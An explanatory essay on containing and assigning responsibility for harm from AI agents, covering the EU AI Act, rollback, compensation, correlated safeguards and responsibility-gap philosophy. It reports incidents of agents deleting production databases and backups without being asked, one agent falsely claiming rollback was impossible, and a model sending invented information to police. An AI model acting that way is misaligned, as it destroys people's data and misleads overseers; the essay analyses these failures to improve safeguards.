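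Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design systems that it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness, so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to override or reverse the system's output and halt it in a safe state, with a stop button or a similar procedure. Article 15 requires these systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. It lists backup or fail-safe plans as one way to achieve this, but does not always require them.

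These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force in July postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used for purposes the Act lists, including hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Many agents will fall outside both groups. A tool that only reschedules clinic appointments might well be one of them, though it can still interrupt someone's treatment.

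### Saved states and rollback

Once the system has stopped, the simplest way to repair the damage is to return to a saved state, but people have to know that one exists. In July 2025, Replit's agent deleted a live database belonging to the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin. *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the data covered more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The agent told Lemkin that rollback was impossible, but *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (The Register, 2025) reports that it worked.

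The agent's mistaken claim about recovery could have done as much harm as the deletion. A user who believed it might have spent weeks rebuilding the data by hand. People therefore need a list of saved versions and a restore button that they can use without relying on what the agent tells them.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. He said the company had begun automatically separating customers' live databases from their development databases, improved its rollback systems and started work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. Today, restoring a development checkpoint returns the code, the database and the agent's memory to the same moment. Customers can restore live data to any second of the past seven days by default, and those on more expensive plans can extend this to 28 days. They can also schedule daily backups, which cost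 less but offer fewer restore points.

The separation is not complete, though. If customers have used the agent to change the structure of the development database, Replit makes the same changes to the live database when they publish the app. Publishing can therefore delete a table from the live database if the agent has deleted it in development.

Restoring data also has drawbacks. Suppose an agent corrupts an online shop's prices at noon and the owner notices at 6 p.m. Going back to 11:59 repairs the prices but erases six hours of orders, which she has to re-enter from emails and payment records. If she notices after eight days, a seven-day history is too short. And because the restore replaces live data, choosing the wrong time can do more damage. Replit's customers have to read a warning and type "restore" before they can restore a daily copy.

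A backup can also fail when somebody needs it. In October 2026 the Swedish broadcaster TV4 confirmed that the finished edit of a reality show, *The Challenge Sverige*, had disappeared. TV4 moved the premiere from 22 November to 2027. Digital Trends' *A TV show’s entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent* reports that, according to the newspaper Aftonbladet's sources, the production company Mastiff gave an AI agent access to its server and the agent deleted the season. TV4 disputes this. After an investigation, it blamed "the human factor" and not AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*. TV4 has kept the details private, so outsiders can't tell who is right.

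TV4 says that the backup failed. Only the raw footage survived, and the production team has to edit the whole season again. A working backup would have saved the edit whether a person or an agent had deleted it.

People made the same mistake before there were AI agents. GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, lost its main database in January 2017 after an engineer cleared the wrong folder. In *A Backup You Haven't Restored Is Just a Hypothesis*, Tokar (2026) describes how several of the company's backup systems turned out to be unusable, and how it recovered using a six-hour-old copy from a test environment. The lesson is to restore a backup to a spare machine now and then and check that the data are complete.

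### Compensating for what nobody can restore

Some effects, such as a payment in someone else's account, lie outside any system the developer or operator controls. *Always-On Agents* (2026) notes that such effects often can't literally be undone. A *compensating action* offsets them with a new step, such as a refund after a wrong charge.

The method comes from database research. In 1987 Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed the *saga*, which breaks a long job into small steps and pairs each step with an action that offsets it. Suppose an agent books a flight for $400 and a hotel for $300, but then can't get the concert ticket that was the reason for the trip. It cancels the hotel and then the flight. The traveller still loses $50 if the airline keeps that much as a fee.

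GoEX offers two ways to undo changes to a database. With *versioning*, the changes stay provisional until the user accepts them. She can always go back, but the system runs more slowly and other people may have to wait. With *reversal*, each change takes effect at once, and the model writes a second command to undo it. The model also creates a simplified copy of the database on which GoEX can test that command. Because the same model writes the change, the reversal and the test, one misunderstanding could spoil all three.

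For other online services, GoEX records whether a reversal worked, so the model should be wrong at most once. One mistake is tolerable with a chat message but not with a large bank transfer. Developers who need a guarantee can restrict the agent to actions they know are reversible.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2025) takes a broader view. Its *rollback infrastructure* includes both the tools for voiding an agent's actions and a way for people to request that. A request channel could matter most to third parties. If a stranger's agent wrongly charges someone's account, she can't undo the charge in the stranger's software, but she could ask a bank to reverse it.

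Much of the research in 2026 concerns failures during recovery itself. Suppose an agent pays a $2,000 invoice at 10:05 and crashes a minute later. The operator restores it to its state at 10:00, before the payment, so it pays again. A payment service can refuse a second request with the same reference number, but *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* points out that a restored agent may write a slightly different request, which the service treats as new. A prototype called ACRFence logs effects that have already left the system, but the log prevents the second payment only if the system has recognised the first as irreversible.

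Sometimes the agent can't tell whether the first payment went through, for instance if the connection broke. Paying again could charge the customer twice, but doing nothing could leave the bill unpaid. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) studies how an agent should choose what evidence to look for before it continues. Here, the agent could start by checking the bank's list of transactions. If the bank offers neither such a list nor protection against duplicate payments, the agent's own records can't substitute for them.

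Restoring the agent's memory is also tricky. An agent that remembers creating a file will look for it even after a rollback has removed it. But if the rollback erases all memory of the attempt, the agent may repeat the mistake. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores both the agent's memory and its surroundings, then adds information about the failed attempts. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) similarly discards the agent's outdated beliefs about its surroundings but keeps general lessons.

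Telling the model to clean up after itself would be the quickest solution, but *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) warns that each retry complicates the situation and makes another mistake more likely. It also criticises SagaLLM, a 2025 system that relies on a model to find the compensating action for each step. STRATUS, a system described in *POLAR* (2026), saves the state before each group of changes and logs its actions. It uses a severity score to decide whether to keep the changes or have a separate "undo agent" reverse them.

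Most of this work is still at an early stage. *Always-On Agents* examined 435 works of research on agents that keep a memory over time and found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27, or about 6%. The figure covers research, so commercial products may do better or worse.

Compensation often leaves some harm in place, however good the software becomes. In July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent invented information about an unsolved murder to an American police website while carrying out test tasks, according to Observator News' *Un sezon întreg al unui reality-show, pierdut înainte de premieră*. Police who receive a correction can ignore such a message, but they can't recover any time they have already spent on it. Similarly, money can pay for an injured person's treatment without restoring their health.

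### Barriers that fail together

Suppose an agent works behind three safety barriers, each of which fails 1 time in 10. If they fail independently, all three fail together only 1 time in 1,000, since 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001. Now suppose they all rely on one component, such as a single administrator account, that fails 1 time in 50. The chance that nothing stops the harm is then

1/50 + 49/50 × 1/1,000 ≈ 0.021

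or about 1 in 48. Improving the barriers hardly helps. If each failed only 1 time in 100, the overall figure would still be about 1 in 50. Making the shared component twice as reliable would reduce it to about 1 in 91.

Components shared by a database and its backups are easy to overlook. Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds* reports that an AI agent deleted the live database of the software company PocketOS together with its latest backups, which were on the same storage volume. Hindustan Times' *Claude AI wipes German founder’s production database, Indian-origin peer slams ‘childish’ prompt* reports that an agent deleted two and a half years of students' homework and projects at DataTalksClub, an online course platform run by Alexey Grigorev, and that the automatic backups disappeared with the database. His cloud provider helped him recover the data.

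Barriers are more independent if no single mistake can disable them all. An operator can keep one copy of its data with another company, under a login the agent never receives. A developer can delay deletions by a week, so that there is time to reverse even an administrator's mistake. OpenAI would have had a more independent check on its GPT-4o update if its expert testers could have blocked the release.

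### Do more safeguards mean more failures?

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that safeguards can themselves cause accidents in systems whose parts interact in ways nobody fully understands and where one event quickly leads to the next. Every new safeguard adds parts that can fail and new ways for them to interact. One of his examples is the Fermi reactor near Detroit, where in 1966 a piece of metal that the designers had added late, as a safety measure, came loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and some of the fuel melted.

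Safeguards for agents can also cause problems. A rollback can make an agent pay an invoice twice. If several agents work on the same data, undoing one agent's changes may disrupt what the others have built on them. In San Francisco, confirmations that Waymo introduced out of caution helped to block streets.

A new barrier can reduce or increase total harm, depending on how often it causes failures and how serious they are. Suppose serious harm gets past an agent's existing barriers once in 1,000 tasks. A new barrier prevents 90% of this harm but causes a failure of its own once in 500 tasks. The failure rate then rises from 1 to about 2.1 per 1,000 tasks. The barrier is still worth adding if the new failures are delayed emails and the old ones were lost databases, but not if both are equally bad.

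Perrow's objection is therefore a reason to choose safeguards carefully. It has little force against measures that make a system simpler, such as removing an agent's permission to delete. A delay also helps, because it gives people time to interrupt the chain of events. The objection is strongest against automatic recovery tools with wide powers, since a tool that can restore every database can also overwrite them all.

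People can also cancel out a safeguard by taking more risks, which psychologists call *risk compensation*. Hansson mentions drivers with better brakes. In a well-known study of Munich taxis from the 1980s, drivers with anti-lock brakes drove less carefully and had about as many accidents as drivers without them. The effect is often only partial, and seat belts, for example, still save many lives.

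Grigorev's account suggests that the same thing happens with agents. He admitted that he had relied too heavily on the agent and on backups he assumed existed, and had not fully tested whether he could restore them. He now reviews every plan himself and carries out every destructive action by hand. GoEX shows why it is tempting to supervise agents less, since it presents undo as a way to do so. That can be reasonable, but losses fall only if undo prevents more damage than the extra unsupervised work causes.

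### What developers must supply and what only operators can do

Article 14 of the AI Act distinguishes oversight measures that the developer builds into a system from those that the developer identifies for the operator to carry out. The same distinction is useful for products the Act does not cover.

| Measure | What the developer must supply | What only the operator can do |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Separate permissions to read, change, send and delete, with narrow settings at the start | Decide which ones the job needs, and withdraw them when the job changes |
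| Confirmation | A pause before irreversible actions, with a preview of their effects | Choose someone who understands the work, and give her time to check |
| Staged release | A small first release, with the old version ready to return | Try the new version on work where mistakes do little harm |
| Monitoring | A record that the agent can't alter, and alerts | Know what is normal, and have someone read the alerts |
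| Stopping | A switch outside the model that also cancels waiting tasks | Let staff use it, and keep a way to work without the agent |
| Rollback | Saved states, and a restore tool that works without the agent | Keep a separate copy of important data, and practise restoring it |
| Compensation | A record of outside effects, and reversals that match them | Contact the people affected, and put right what software can't |

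The developer has to do its part first, because an operator can't reverse changes that nobody recorded. But the developer can't do the operator's part, since it doesn't know the clinic's patients.

How much the developer can leave to the operator depends on who the operator is. A bank can employ people to test its backups every month, but the physiotherapist who pays $20 a month for the scheduling agent will probably never test hers. For customers like her, the developer should turn backups on from the start and store them where the agent can't reach them. It should also test regularly that they can be restored, and show her the date of the last successful test.

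## Is anyone to blame for a failure that nobody could foresee?

Even if a developer supplies every safeguard on that list, its agent can still harm someone in a way nobody expected. The people harmed will want to know who is at fault, but according to a well-known argument, sometimes nobody is.

### The argument for a responsibility gap

When a machine causes harm, people traditionally blame its maker or its operator. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that this stops being fair once machines learn, because the maker and operator can no longer predict what they will do. In outline, the argument runs:

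1. It is fair to blame someone for a harm only if they could foresee it and had enough control to prevent it.
2. Nobody can sufficiently foresee or control what some learning systems do.
3. The system is not a moral agent, so it makes no sense to blame the system instead.
4. Therefore, some harms have nobody to blame.

The first premise matches how people treat ordinary accidents. If a car's brakes fail the day after a thorough service, nobody blames the driver. Matthias thought society could either give up learning machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't bridge.

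The best-known example of this argument comes from Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007). An autonomous military aircraft, without malfunctioning, bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It may have calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a military burden. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime, but Sparrow argues that nobody could fairly be tried for what the aircraft did. He thinks blaming the programmers or the commanding officer would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home, and punishing the aircraft would be pointless because it can't suffer. Since a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for the killing, Sparrow concludes that armies should not use such weapons.

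The argument concerns blame, not legal liability. Most critics attack the second premise or deny that the conclusion is troubling.

### Do existing practices already settle who is to blame?

A simple reply is that nobody had to use an unpredictable system. Vallor and Vierkant (2024) give the usual answer in *Find the Gap*, that refusing such systems would also mean losing their benefits. A hospital that rejects a more accurate diagnostic tool because it can't predict the tool's errors will make more errors overall.

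The philosopher Daniel Tigard denies that there is a responsibility gap. He argues that people already hold owners to account for dogs that bite unexpectedly, and demand answers from one another even though adults often can't give the real reasons for what they did. He thinks people can respond to AI in the same way, partly by demanding that designers and users do better in future. This shows that people can respond to a harm they didn't predict, but not that anyone deserves blame for it. A dog owner who took every reasonable precaution may owe the victim money and a promise to use a muzzle, yet have done nothing wrong.

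Under Peter Königs's narrower test, a responsibility gap can arise only if the harm did not result from carelessness or malice, which rules out many supposed gaps. If the clinic's developer had seen its agent empty calendars in tests and released it anyway, the developer would be to blame in the ordinary way. But the test is hard to apply without a standard for carelessness when nobody can predict the system's mistakes.

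In *Instrumental Robots*, Köhler (2020) looks for the answer in the rules for using tools. He is replying to Sven Nyholm, who compares people and AI systems to partners in a joint activity. In one of Nyholm's examples, an adult directs an armed child in a bank robbery, and the adult is responsible although the child does most of the work. Köhler objects that partners need a shared intention. A passenger in a self-driving car needn't share an intention with the car, since she is using it to get home.

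People also use animals as instruments, and rules already exist for that. Someone who trains police dogs must prepare them properly for the job and warn the handlers about the dangers. The handlers must keep the dogs away from bystanders. Köhler thinks AI developers should face stricter rules than dog trainers because developers have much more control over what they make.

Köhler distinguishes two ways in which a system can be unpredictable. With some systems, nobody can tell whether or how they will do their job. Using such a system is harmless if it is a chess program but reckless if it is an armed robot, and whoever chose to use the robot is responsible for the result. Other systems are reliable, but nobody can rule out a harmful mistake. Responsibility then depends on the size of the risk, the severity of the harm and the precautions people took. If the risk was small and everyone took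 due care, Köhler calls the harm an accident, and he thinks it is proper that nobody is responsible for it.

Matthias could agree that such cases exist. He and Köhler disagree about whether these cases call for new ideas about responsibility, and Köhler's comparison with familiar tools makes it doubtful that they do. The comparison with dogs is limited, though, because a dog's strange behaviour is usually peculiar to that dog, whereas thousands of customers may run copies of the same faulty agent. The first time the agent misreads a doctor's holiday, the result may be an accident. It is no longer an accident when the same thing happens again because the developer learned of the fault and changed nothing.

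### More than one gap

*Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* (Kneer and Christen, 2024) summarises a proposal by Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci, who distinguish four responsibility gaps. In a *culpability gap*, which Matthias described, nobody is a fair target for blame. A *moral accountability gap* arises when people can't understand or explain what a complex system did, and a *public accountability gap* arises when citizens can't get an explanation for a public agency's decision. An *active responsibility gap* arises when the people who design or use a system lack the awareness, ability or motivation to meet their obligations.

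These gaps need different remedies. A reliable record of the scheduling agent's actions would help the clinic explain the 40 cancellations, but it wouldn't make anyone blameworthy for them. A public hospital could give patients a right to an explanation. If the developer's engineers all assume that patient safety is somebody else's job, the company needs to assign it to one of them.

The proposal shows that a patient can get an explanation and a safer product even if nobody deserves blame. It doesn't refute Matthias, whose concern was culpability. But closing the active gap can shrink the culpability gap, because it is fair to blame an engineer who neglects a clear duty she has the means to fulfil.

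### Taking responsibility without being at fault

Another reply is that someone should take responsibility even when nobody is at fault. The philosopher David Enoch has argued that people can take responsibility for things that were not their fault, and sometimes ought to. A father whose small child breaks a neighbour's window may be blameless, but he should still go to the neighbour and take responsibility for it. Maximilian Kiener applies a similar idea to AI, arguing that people have the power to take on responsibility that would otherwise belong to nobody.

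*Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* (Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby, 2023) examines this question through a medical example. A radiologist suspects that a tumour is malignant, but an AI tool with a better record than his classifies it as benign with high confidence. He has disagreed with the tool before and been wrong, so he accepts its answer and doesn't recommend a biopsy. The tumour is malignant, and the patient dies because treatment starts too late.

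Lang and colleagues think the radiologist remains responsible for his ordinary duties, but not for errors in the tool that he could not explain or predict. They still want him to tell the patient that he relied on a technology that rarely makes mistakes, that this caused grave harm, and that he is sorry. The hospital should help with the costs, and the developer should study the error and try to improve the tool.

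Lang and colleagues use the idea of *forced supererogation*, borrowed from Shlomo Cohen, to explain why people should take responsibility for a failure they are not to blame for. An act is supererogatory if it goes beyond duty, such as running into a burning house to save a stranger. In a forced case there is no acceptable middle option. Taking responsibility is especially praiseworthy, while refusing is wrong, though not blameworthy. It is puzzling that refusing could be wrong but not blameworthy, because someone who does wrong normally escapes blame by having an excuse, such as ignorance or pressure, and a company that understands the situation and refuses to help has neither excuse.

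Their other, more convincing reason is that the hospital and the developer chose a tool knowing that nobody could see how it reached its conclusions. They accepted its unexplained errors, though they didn't intend them, in exchange for better results overall, and that gives them a reason to answer for the errors. This also brings the argument closer to Köhler's position, since the hospital and the developer are now answering for a risk they knowingly took.

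A doctor may worry that such an apology will lead to a lawsuit. Lang and colleagues reply that a more accurate tool should reduce the total number of errors, so doctors should face less liability overall. This is true of the profession as a whole, but it may not reassure a doctor whose patient sues.

People can also take responsibility in advance. In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens propose "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of sufficiently high standing accepts responsibility for whatever a military robot does. A software company could ask a senior manager to accept responsibility in writing for an agent before its release, which would give her a strong reason to ask what the agent could destroy.

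Companies might appoint a scapegoat to take responsibility. Vallor and Vierkant complain that Kiener's approach doesn't fully explain why it matters who takes it. If a developer paid an actor to apologise for its agents, the clinic's patients would rightly feel cheated. The person who takes responsibility should be able to change the product or at least put right some of the damage. Doing so doesn't make her guilty, but it gives her duties to explain and repair, which may matter more to the patient than finding a culprit.

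### Is a developer to blame for everything or for nothing?

Søgaard and Stamatiou (2025) argue in *Mele's Digital Zygote* that there is no responsibility gap unique to AI, but only because human responsibility has the same problem. In one of their examples, a spam filter catches an email with a child's positive HIV test. The parents never see it, treatment doesn't begin, and the child dies. They ask whether the filter's developer is responsible, leaving aside intentional harm and liability without fault.

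Søgaard and Stamatiou consider two main arguments for blaming the developer. According to the *negligence argument*, developers have the knowledge and control to reduce harmful errors, so they are to blame if they fail to prevent a foreseeable one. Søgaard and Stamatiou think this argument fails for neural networks. Training is partly random and can end in any of a huge number of states, none of them known to be the best, and the data keep changing after release. They conclude that nobody can tell which predictions a developer could have foreseen.

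Under the *argument from benefit* (also called the Flipside Argument), a developer can be responsible for a failure it could not have foreseen. The developer earns money and reputation from its network's good predictions, so it should also answer for the bad ones. This would make it responsible for every prediction, since any of them might have brought a reward.

The two arguments produce a dilemma. If benefit is enough for responsibility, the developer is responsible for everything its network does, but if responsibility requires foresight, the developer is responsible for nothing. Søgaard and Stamatiou see no principled position between the two.

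To test this, Søgaard and Stamatiou adapt a thought experiment by the philosopher Alfred Mele. Diana, who knows the laws of nature and the state of the entire universe, creates a fertilised egg so that the man who grows from it, Ernie, will do a particular thing thirty years later. When he does it, many people feel that Diana is responsible. In Søgaard and Stamatiou's version, Diana is an ordinary programmer and Ernie is a neural network with 80 billion parameters. Even if she wants the network to cause a certain event, she can't calculate whether it will. The argument for holding her responsible assumed that she could, so it is now an open question whether she is responsible, especially if she meant well.

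They then argue that people are no more predictable than networks. Genes vary randomly, experiences come in an unpredictable order, and nobody has reason to think that a person becomes the best possible version of themselves. If these facts rule out selective blame for a network's predictions, they also rule it out for human actions.

The law faced a similar choice in the American case *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928). A railway guard helping a passenger onto a train knocked a parcel out of his arms. It contained fireworks, which exploded. Some scales fell over far down the platform and injured a woman. Most of the judges held that the railway was not liable to her. As Søgaard and Stamatiou read the case, the majority thought people are liable only for the kinds of harm that foreseeably follow from their carelessness, while the minority thought a careless person is liable for all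 the consequences. They think the majority's test can't work for neural networks, leaving a choice between full responsibility, which would scare off developers, and none, which would scare off users.

Søgaard and Stamatiou suggest avoiding the dilemma by asking whom society needs to restrain to prevent future harm. It is right to stop a gunman from entering a school even if a brain tumour is controlling his behaviour. Likewise, regulators can remove a harmful spam filter from the market without deciding whether its developer is guilty. But they admit that this doesn't fully solve the problem, because nobody can tell beforehand which well-meaning developer will produce the harmful network.

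### Does the dilemma survive if we look at the missing safeguard?

The argument that nobody can foresee a network's errors depends on a demanding definition of foreseeability. Søgaard and Stamatiou call an event foreseeable if most people would consider it highly probable in the circumstances. By that standard, a drunk driver with a 99% chance of getting home safely can't foresee a crash. We still blame him, because negligence requires only that he should have recognised the risk.

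Randomness in training doesn't make failures entirely unforeseeable. Nobody can track the individual molecules in a tyre, yet its pressure is easy to predict. In the same way, a developer can test a finished spam filter and learn that it wrongly catches about one genuine message in a thousand. The developer can't predict which one it will catch next, but knows that some of those messages will matter.

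A developer can be negligent in how its filter handles wrongly caught messages, even if nobody could have foreseen the mistake. If the filter deletes a message containing a test result, the parents have no chance of finding it. Moving caught messages to a folder and sending the parents a daily list would give them a chance, and a developer that doesn't do this has left out a cheap and obvious protection.

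The clinic's failure shows how a developer can be partly to blame for a failure that nobody could foresee. A limit of three cancellations a day would have kept the total to nine at most, instead of 40. Suppose nobody could have predicted the holiday error, but any competent developer would have included the limit. The developer would then be to blame for at least 31 cancellations, and the other nine might be accidental.

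Constantinescu (2025), in *Do GenAI avatars open new responsibility gaps?*, distinguishes control over a process from control over its outcome. For AI avatars that act on behalf of real people, she counts outcome control and a right of veto among the conditions for holding those people responsible. A daily limit gives a developer some control over outcomes. It caps the number of patients that one misinterpretation of a holiday can affect, even though the developer can't control how the agent interprets the holiday.

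The majority's principle in *Palsgraf* can then be applied too, because it concerns kinds of harm. The guard had no reason to expect an explosion from an ordinary-looking parcel, but a developer that lets an agent cancel appointments has good reason to expect that it will sometimes cancel the wrong ones. To a lesser extent, responsibility can also depend on who benefits. A company that profits from a risk may fairly have to pay for the damage without being guilty of anything, as an insurer pays claims.

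A further problem, raised by Søgaard and Stamatiou, is that negligence depends on what a careful member of the profession would do, and a young profession may not be fit to set its own standard. For containment, much of the standard can come from older fields. Database engineers kept backups and banks limited cash withdrawals long before AI agents existed. Developers of chatbots that comfort lonely people have no such tradition to draw on, so it is harder to say what they should have built.

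The dilemma is therefore much weaker for agents, whose actions developers can limit, than for advice, where a single wrong answer may do all the damage. The radiologist's tool could flag uncertain cases for a second opinion, but this wouldn't help with a wrong answer given with high confidence. If no reasonable safeguard existed and using the tool was justified, the remaining harm may well be nobody's fault.

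A missing safeguard looks obvious after a disaster, so judging developers by their safeguards can also be unfair. A fair judgment considers whether the developer should have included the safeguard, given what people knew before the release and what it would have cost. Two developers can be equally careless and get very different results, for example if both left out the daily limit but only one had a customer with a last-minute holiday. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether the unlucky developer deserves more blame, a problem they call *moral luck*, and looking at safeguards doesn't resolve it.

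### Are the people in charge vulnerable to blame?

Vallor and Vierkant think the debate about foresight and control misses the main problem. Psychologists have found in experiments, some of them disputed, that people often don't know why they acted and may invent reasons afterwards. If responsibility required full knowledge and control, hardly anyone would be responsible for anything.

Vallor and Vierkant prefer theories on which blame helps people become more responsible. Being responsible is a skill that people maintain through one another's reactions. Someone who sees the anger or pain she has caused may feel ashamed and take more care next time. This works only if she is vulnerable to those reactions. An AI system isn't, and companies often shield the people behind it. They call this the *vulnerability gap*.

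Suppose two wrong diagnoses each leave a patient permanently disabled. In the first case, a doctor makes the mistake and can't explain why. She still has to face the patient, and she may lose her reputation or her job. In the second, the patient uploads test results to an automated system. A medical professional checks samples of its output, alongside engineers and data scientists, but none of them has met the patient, and nobody knows who should answer to him. If a single doctor had invented, built and deployed the system, it would be clear that she should answer, even if she understood its error no better than the team did. The difference therefore lies in how the organisation divides the work.

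The person who answers for a failure must be both within reach of the people affected and able to change something. At an airline desk, an employee faces stranded passengers whom an automated system has rebooked. She is vulnerable to their anger, but she didn't cause the problem and can't fix it, so blaming her is unfair and teaches the airline nothing. For the scheduling agent, the person who answers could be a product manager who has to read patients' complaints and can order a limit on cancellations.

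Large companies had this gap before AI, and Vallor and Vierkant don't claim that it is new. They leave a full solution for later work. One risk with their account is that fear of blame, which can make people more careful, can also make them hide mistakes. Cruise's staff had reasons to fear the regulators' reaction, and the company omitted the dragging from its written reports. An organisation that wants its staff to learn from blame has to make an honest report safer for them than silence.

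### What people in three countries thought

The philosopher John Danaher expects people to keep looking for someone to punish even when nobody deserves it, which he calls a *retribution gap*. Kneer and Christen turned Sparrow's example into an experiment to see whom people would hold responsible. They recruited 398 people online in the US, Japan and Germany. After they excluded those who failed an attention check, answered too quickly or were not native speakers, 307 remained (103 Americans, 87 Japanese and 117 Germans).

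Participants read about a General Smith who sends an aircraft to attack a factory. The pilot instead bombs a column of surrendering soldiers and kills them all. Half the participants, chosen at random, read that the pilot was an experienced human called Woods, and the rest read that it was EMEX2, an AI system able to make its own decisions. They all rated from 1 to 7 how wrong the bombing was and how responsible the pilot and the general were. They answered separate questions about causal and moral responsibility, which encouraged them not to confuse the two.

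They judged the bombing about equally wrong in both versions but divided the responsibility differently. The table gives the shift in standard deviations, which measure how much individual ratings vary. By a common rule of thumb, 0.5 is a medium difference and 0.8 is a large one.

| Country | How much more moral responsibility the human pilot got than the AI pilot | How much more the general got when he sent the AI |
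|---|---|---|
| US | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Japan | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Germany | 1.22 | 0.73 |

Participants held both the general and the AI morally responsible, rather than assigning the general all the responsibility that a human pilot would have had. The AI's average rating was above the midpoint of the scale in the US and Germany, and not clearly different from it in Japan. When Kneer and Christen averaged the ratings of pilot and general, they found no significant difference between the human and AI versions. With only about 50 people for each version in each country, they could have missed a small one.

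The study used only one story, about a deliberate war crime, which is very different from a scheduling error. All three countries are rich democracies. The questions covered only the pilot and the general, so the answers don't show how much people would blame the company that built the aircraft.

Such attitudes can show where blame is likely to fall. If people readily blame an AI system, a company can protect itself by saying "the AI did it", which Kneer and Christen consider a serious threat. A public that insists on finding a culprit may also make the opposite mistake and blame a careful engineer.

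People's attitudes about blame can't show who deserves it. Villagers once agreed that witches were to blame for failed harvests, and they were wrong. The participants also thought a machine was morally responsible, which hardly any philosopher accepts. Anyone who cites their view of the general as evidence that there is no responsibility gap therefore needs a separate reason to reject their view of the machine.

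## How should responsibility be divided among developers, operators and users?

Most AI products combine the work of several companies. After a failure, people have to settle which company should have prevented it, who deserves blame and who should pay. In April 2026, an AI agent deleted the live database and latest backups of PocketOS, a small software firm, and four companies contributed to the loss.

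### The PocketOS deletion

The operator was PocketOS, which makes software that car rental firms use for bookings, payments and customer records. The agent came from Cursor, which makes a coding tool, and ran on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Railway, the host, ran the servers that stored PocketOS's data.

Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, published his account the day after the deletion (Crane, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*). On Friday 24 April, the agent was doing a routine task in a test version of the software when it found that some login details didn't match. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume, which nobody had asked it to do. The deletion took nine seconds. The volume held the live database, and Railway stored the backups in the same place.

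Crane alerted two of Railway's leaders on X within ten minutes. On Saturday morning, drivers arrived to collect their cars and the rental firms had no record of them. PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy, while Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Firms that had signed up more recently had lost their accounts, but the payment system kept billing them. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover the data.

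Railway eventually restored the data. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, reports that this took less than 30 minutes once Crane and its chief executive, Jake Cooper, were in touch. Accounts differ on other details. Leib dates Crane's announcement of the recovery to Sunday, but Euronews' *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (2026) dates it to Monday. International Business Times UK's *Startup Says AI Agent Went Rogue, Deleted Database, and Broke Live Systems* (2026) reports that systems were offline for more than 30 hours, although Crane had written that the rental firms were working again with the old copy. The Indian Express' *No warning, no confirmation* (2026) still described a partial restoration with large gaps. But PocketOS and Railway agree that the data came back, "apparently in full" according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of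 AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026).

Cooper blamed a "rogue customer AI" holding an access key with full permissions, but his company, Railway, also changed its product. According to the company's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, customers who deleted a volume on Railway's website had 48 hours to change their minds, but a deletion requested by software took effect at once. Railway extended the 48 hours to software requests and began to delay the deletion of backups too.

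The two companies disagree about the key. PocketOS had created it to manage web addresses, and Crane says he had no warning that it also allowed deletions. He claims that Railway offered no narrower keys. Abdelwahab says it did, but admits that Railway's process didn't make it obvious which one to choose.

Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic, and Live Science reported in *I violated every principle I was given* that Anthropic had not yet replied to it. When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it produced a long confession. Live Science points out that such text comes from patterns in the training data and the conversation, so it is poor evidence that the agent understood what it had done.

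### Control, knowledge and benefit

If responsibility depends on *control*, it falls on everyone who could have changed the outcome, which here includes all four companies. Anthropic could have trained its model to ask more reliably before deleting anything. Cursor could have made its tool pause before a deletion, and Railway could have delayed the deletion itself. PocketOS could have kept a recent copy elsewhere.

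If any one of these measures would have saved the data, the loss happened only because all four companies failed. The Shapley value, a method from game theory that divides a joint result according to what each participant adds, would then assign each company 25% of the responsibility. This equal split is not very informative because it ignores that a delay built into Railway's software works every time, whereas training only makes an unwanted deletion less likely. Railway and PocketOS therefore had firmer control over this loss than Anthropic did.

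A party's *knowledge* of the danger increases its responsibility. Railway knew that deletions requested by software were permanent, because it had documented this. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, an employee explained this to another customer, whose volume had disappeared on 13 April. Cursor also had some warning, if Crane is right that one of its staff had acknowledged a "critical bug" in December 2025 after an agent ignored an instruction to stop. A model developer can learn from many customers how often its model acts without permission, but Anthropic had no reason to know where PocketOS kept its backups.

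Crane says he didn't know what the key allowed. But Railway's documentation warned that wiping a volume also deletes its backups, and the warning was still there in August (Railway's *Postgres Backups & Restores*). If responsibility depends on what people knew, it must also depend on what they should have found out. Otherwise, a company could protect itself by never reading a manual. Still, not every unread warning is the customer's fault, and a warning on the screen where Crane created the key would have been much more useful than one in a manual.

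Under the *benefit* principle, people who gain from a risky activity should bear its costs. Suppose the agent saves PocketOS $3,000 a month in programmers' time, while the other three companies together earn $300 a month from PocketOS's subscriptions. PocketOS would then receive about 91% of the benefit, so it would have to bear about 91% of the loss. But a single incident might ruin PocketOS, while each supplier could cover the loss by charging its many customers slightly more.

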